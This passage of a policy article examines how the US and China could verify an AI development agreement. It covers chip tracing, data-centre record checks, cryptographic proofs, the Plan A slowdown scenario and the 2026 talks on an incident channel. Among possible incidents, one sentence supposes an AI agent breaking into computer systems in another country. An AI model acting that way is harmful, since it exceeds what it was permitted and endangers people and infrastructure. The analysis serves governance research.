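| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
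|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Large data centres and chip factories | What the chips are doing | Low, no consent needed | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Unusually large electricity use | Whether the power goes to AI | Low | Usable now |
| Chip tracing | Who has the chips, and where | What the chips are doing | Moderate | About a year for basic export checks |
| Records from inside data centres | Whether the declared work took place | Undeclared sites | High, unless the records stay sealed | One to several years away |
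| Evaluations on site | What a model can do | Models that the evaluators never see | High | In use at some companies, not between states |
| Whistleblowers | Skipped tests, hidden projects, intentions | Anything insiders don't know or won't report | Depends on what they disclose | Possible now, if the law protects them |

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies mainly on tracing chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret sites. The supply chain is easier to watch because only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces, but developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many data centres, so a hidden site may not stand out.

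A chip could also confirm its approximate location by signing messages with a secret key stored inside it. Inspectors would not need to visit, and the owner would reveal little else. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which Avellar helped write, lists chip-tracing checks that governments could introduce in about a year. The checks are meant to enforce American export controls, so they would give the United States information about China's chips but give China none about America's.

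### Checking a known data centre

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to find out:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data that goes into and out of the machines.
2. The operator commits to these records, for instance by handing over digital fingerprints that would expose any later change.
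3. The inspector picks some records at random, and an isolated computer repeats the work to see whether it gives the same result.

The two sides don't need a chip they both trust, because the few parts that must be trusted are small and simple.

Random checks are powerful even when they are rare. If the inspector repeats a share f of the recorded jobs, and n of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is

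1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the inspector repeats one job in a thousand, the chance of detection is about 10 percent for 100 false records, 63 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 3,000. If each job is small, a secret training run would need far more than 3,000 jobs, so detection would be nearly certain. In Gan's model of a pause, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But this applies only to machines that the devices cover, and the inspector must still be able to tell forbidden work from permitted work.

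Repeating the work also risks exposing trade secrets and customers' data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that earlier methods of this kind did not hide a model's architecture, which companies also guard closely. In a test on very small models, proving one piece of output took over a million times as long as producing it. If the inspector asked for proof of only one piece in a billion, this would add about 0.1 percent to the total computing required, though long inputs could add much more.

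Estimates of when verification systems could be ready range from a year or two to several years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in each data centre and a jointly verified site to analyse confidential data.

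Much of this equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo, a firm that builds it, argues for its use in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). In an early test, Amodo spent about 24 hours clearing the memory of one rack of machines to prove that it held nothing forbidden, and over 100 terabytes remained uncleared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips and separate devices attached to them, so that one failure would not defeat the whole system.

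### What leaves little trace

Safety practices are much harder to check than training runs. A company that skips a test uses only slightly less computing power than one that runs it, and satellite images would not show the difference. Inspectors could confirm that a particular test was run on a particular model, but they would need interviews, internal documents or a whistleblower to learn whether staff took the result seriously. Published information is also limited. Only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

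Better algorithms pose a different problem because people can devise them without a data centre. Each improvement also lets developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power restrains developers less over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Checking compliance with the research restrictions would mean monitoring people rather than machines.

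A model in internal use runs on the same kind of chips as one that serves customers. Records from the data centre might show that a model was running, but someone would have to examine its work to learn that it was designing its successor. Evaluators embedded in a company can examine that work, but a rival government's inspectors would have trouble getting the same access.

Verification therefore works better for pacing than for the conditionally safe strategy. Two states that pace themselves each need to see how fast the other is developing AI, and computing power gives a rough measure of that. A state following the conditionally safe strategy needs to see whether its rival took precautions.

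### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 12 researchers from China and the West. They examine how to turn broad aims into specific claims that someone could check. For example, "Developers should test dangerous models" is too vague to verify, but an inspector could check whether a developer ran a named set of tests on an identified model before releasing it.

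The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, these mean inspections or audits by people, cryptographic evidence, and equipment in chips and data centres. An agreement could combine them, so that auditors ask questions no device can answer and devices keep recording after the auditors leave.

Shih and colleagues, including Siddiqui, also draw on past cooperation between rivals. In an earlier paper, Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests. The work helped arms control progress even though the two countries were still rivals.

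For AI, Shih and colleagues recommend research and development that both countries can trust. If one country designed the monitoring equipment alone, the other would have reason to suspect a hidden flaw or a means of spying. Some of the methods are more mature than others, but Shih and colleagues don't present any of them as a finished system. They call for more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry before the two countries settle on practical arrangements.

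This work could begin before either government wants a binding agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Waiting would be risky, because even the optimistic estimate of one to two years is longer than the six to 12 months in Amodei's warning.

### The verified slowdown in Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for such an agreement, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The scenario, better known as Plan A, recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, a US-China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

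Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments first take joint control of new chips. The few companies that make them may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries watch the factories. The governments then trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres, which the other side can audit. AI development continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause development when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

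The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which is different from a 98.5 percent chance of catching a secret project. Plan A assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5 percent and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. Safety then depends on how slowly such a project would advance. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would take more than a decade to give a decisive advantage. The scenario's covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development.

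A response window that long greatly reduces the need for detection. By Gan's formula, a ten-year window would require one finding every 26 years on average, compared with one every 31 months for a 12-month window. A cheater in Gan's model can use all the chips it has accumulated, but in Plan A most of a cheater's chips are in places where its rival would see them restart.

The forecast of a decade depends on how many chips the governments can trace. If they found only 90 percent, the hidden share would be nearly seven times as large. Better algorithms would also help a small project. Plan A makes research public so that no company can conceal a dangerous breakthrough, but a covert project could read that research too. Astral Codex Ten concedes that if academic-grade hardware could one day train a dangerous AI, no deal could work without trust.

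A deal could fail sooner for political reasons. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and considers such a collapse the main risk of going too slowly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor computing power, but not how they would make decisions together. For example, if inspectors reported that a model was close to the ceiling, the two governments would still need a way to settle whether the model had crossed it.

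Other critics compared tracking chips to an Orwellian surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison. The objection is weakest while dangerous AI needs huge data centres, since few people own one. It would be stronger if governments had to track much smaller machines.

### Where the talks stand

The actual talks between the US and China are far less ambitious. The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that Beijing announced this as a formal result of the summit, while Washington made no matching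 statement.

On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry called that month's discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

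After Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

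Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave examples of possible incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Without those reports, a government might have no warning to pass on.

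The channel's value lies in preventing false alarms. Xiao warns that a government might mistake another country's AI accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate, and a quick explanation could prevent this if the other side believed it. The channel would not verify anything, because each government would report only what it knew and chose to share. Earlier hotlines also have a poor record. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

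Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more generally that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

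Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Oxford report finds that rules for data centres look feasible, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The two leaders' most specific shared limit is therefore in one of the hardest areas to verify.

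By early December, neither government had announced a separate session of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Agreement without trust

The United States is pursuing limited cooperation with China while trying to stay ahead. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

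Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but objects to "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase aimed at measures like American export controls. A social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not having published an agenda of its own as of September.

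Some experts think that agreement is possible anyway. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, and on steps to slow down when those signs appear. Verification would only have to be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, similarly argues that the incident channel requires both sides to admit that they share a weakness but not to trust each other first.

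Others think distrust will keep the talks from achieving much. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

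The two camps disagree partly because governments can distrust several things. Monitoring can replace confidence that a rival will keep its word, but it can't reassure a government that inspectors won't also spy, a problem that often blocked arms control. It also can't make a government give up a lead that it values more than mutual restraint. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept Plan A partly because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States, being ahead, would have more to give up, and the scenario simply assumes an American government wise enough to agree.

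Chip tracing is among the verification methods closest to being ready, and a joint slowdown would depend on it. But knowing where China's chips are would also help the United States enforce its export controls. China would therefore have good reason to refuse tracing unless the United States disclosed its own chips too, or relaxed the controls.
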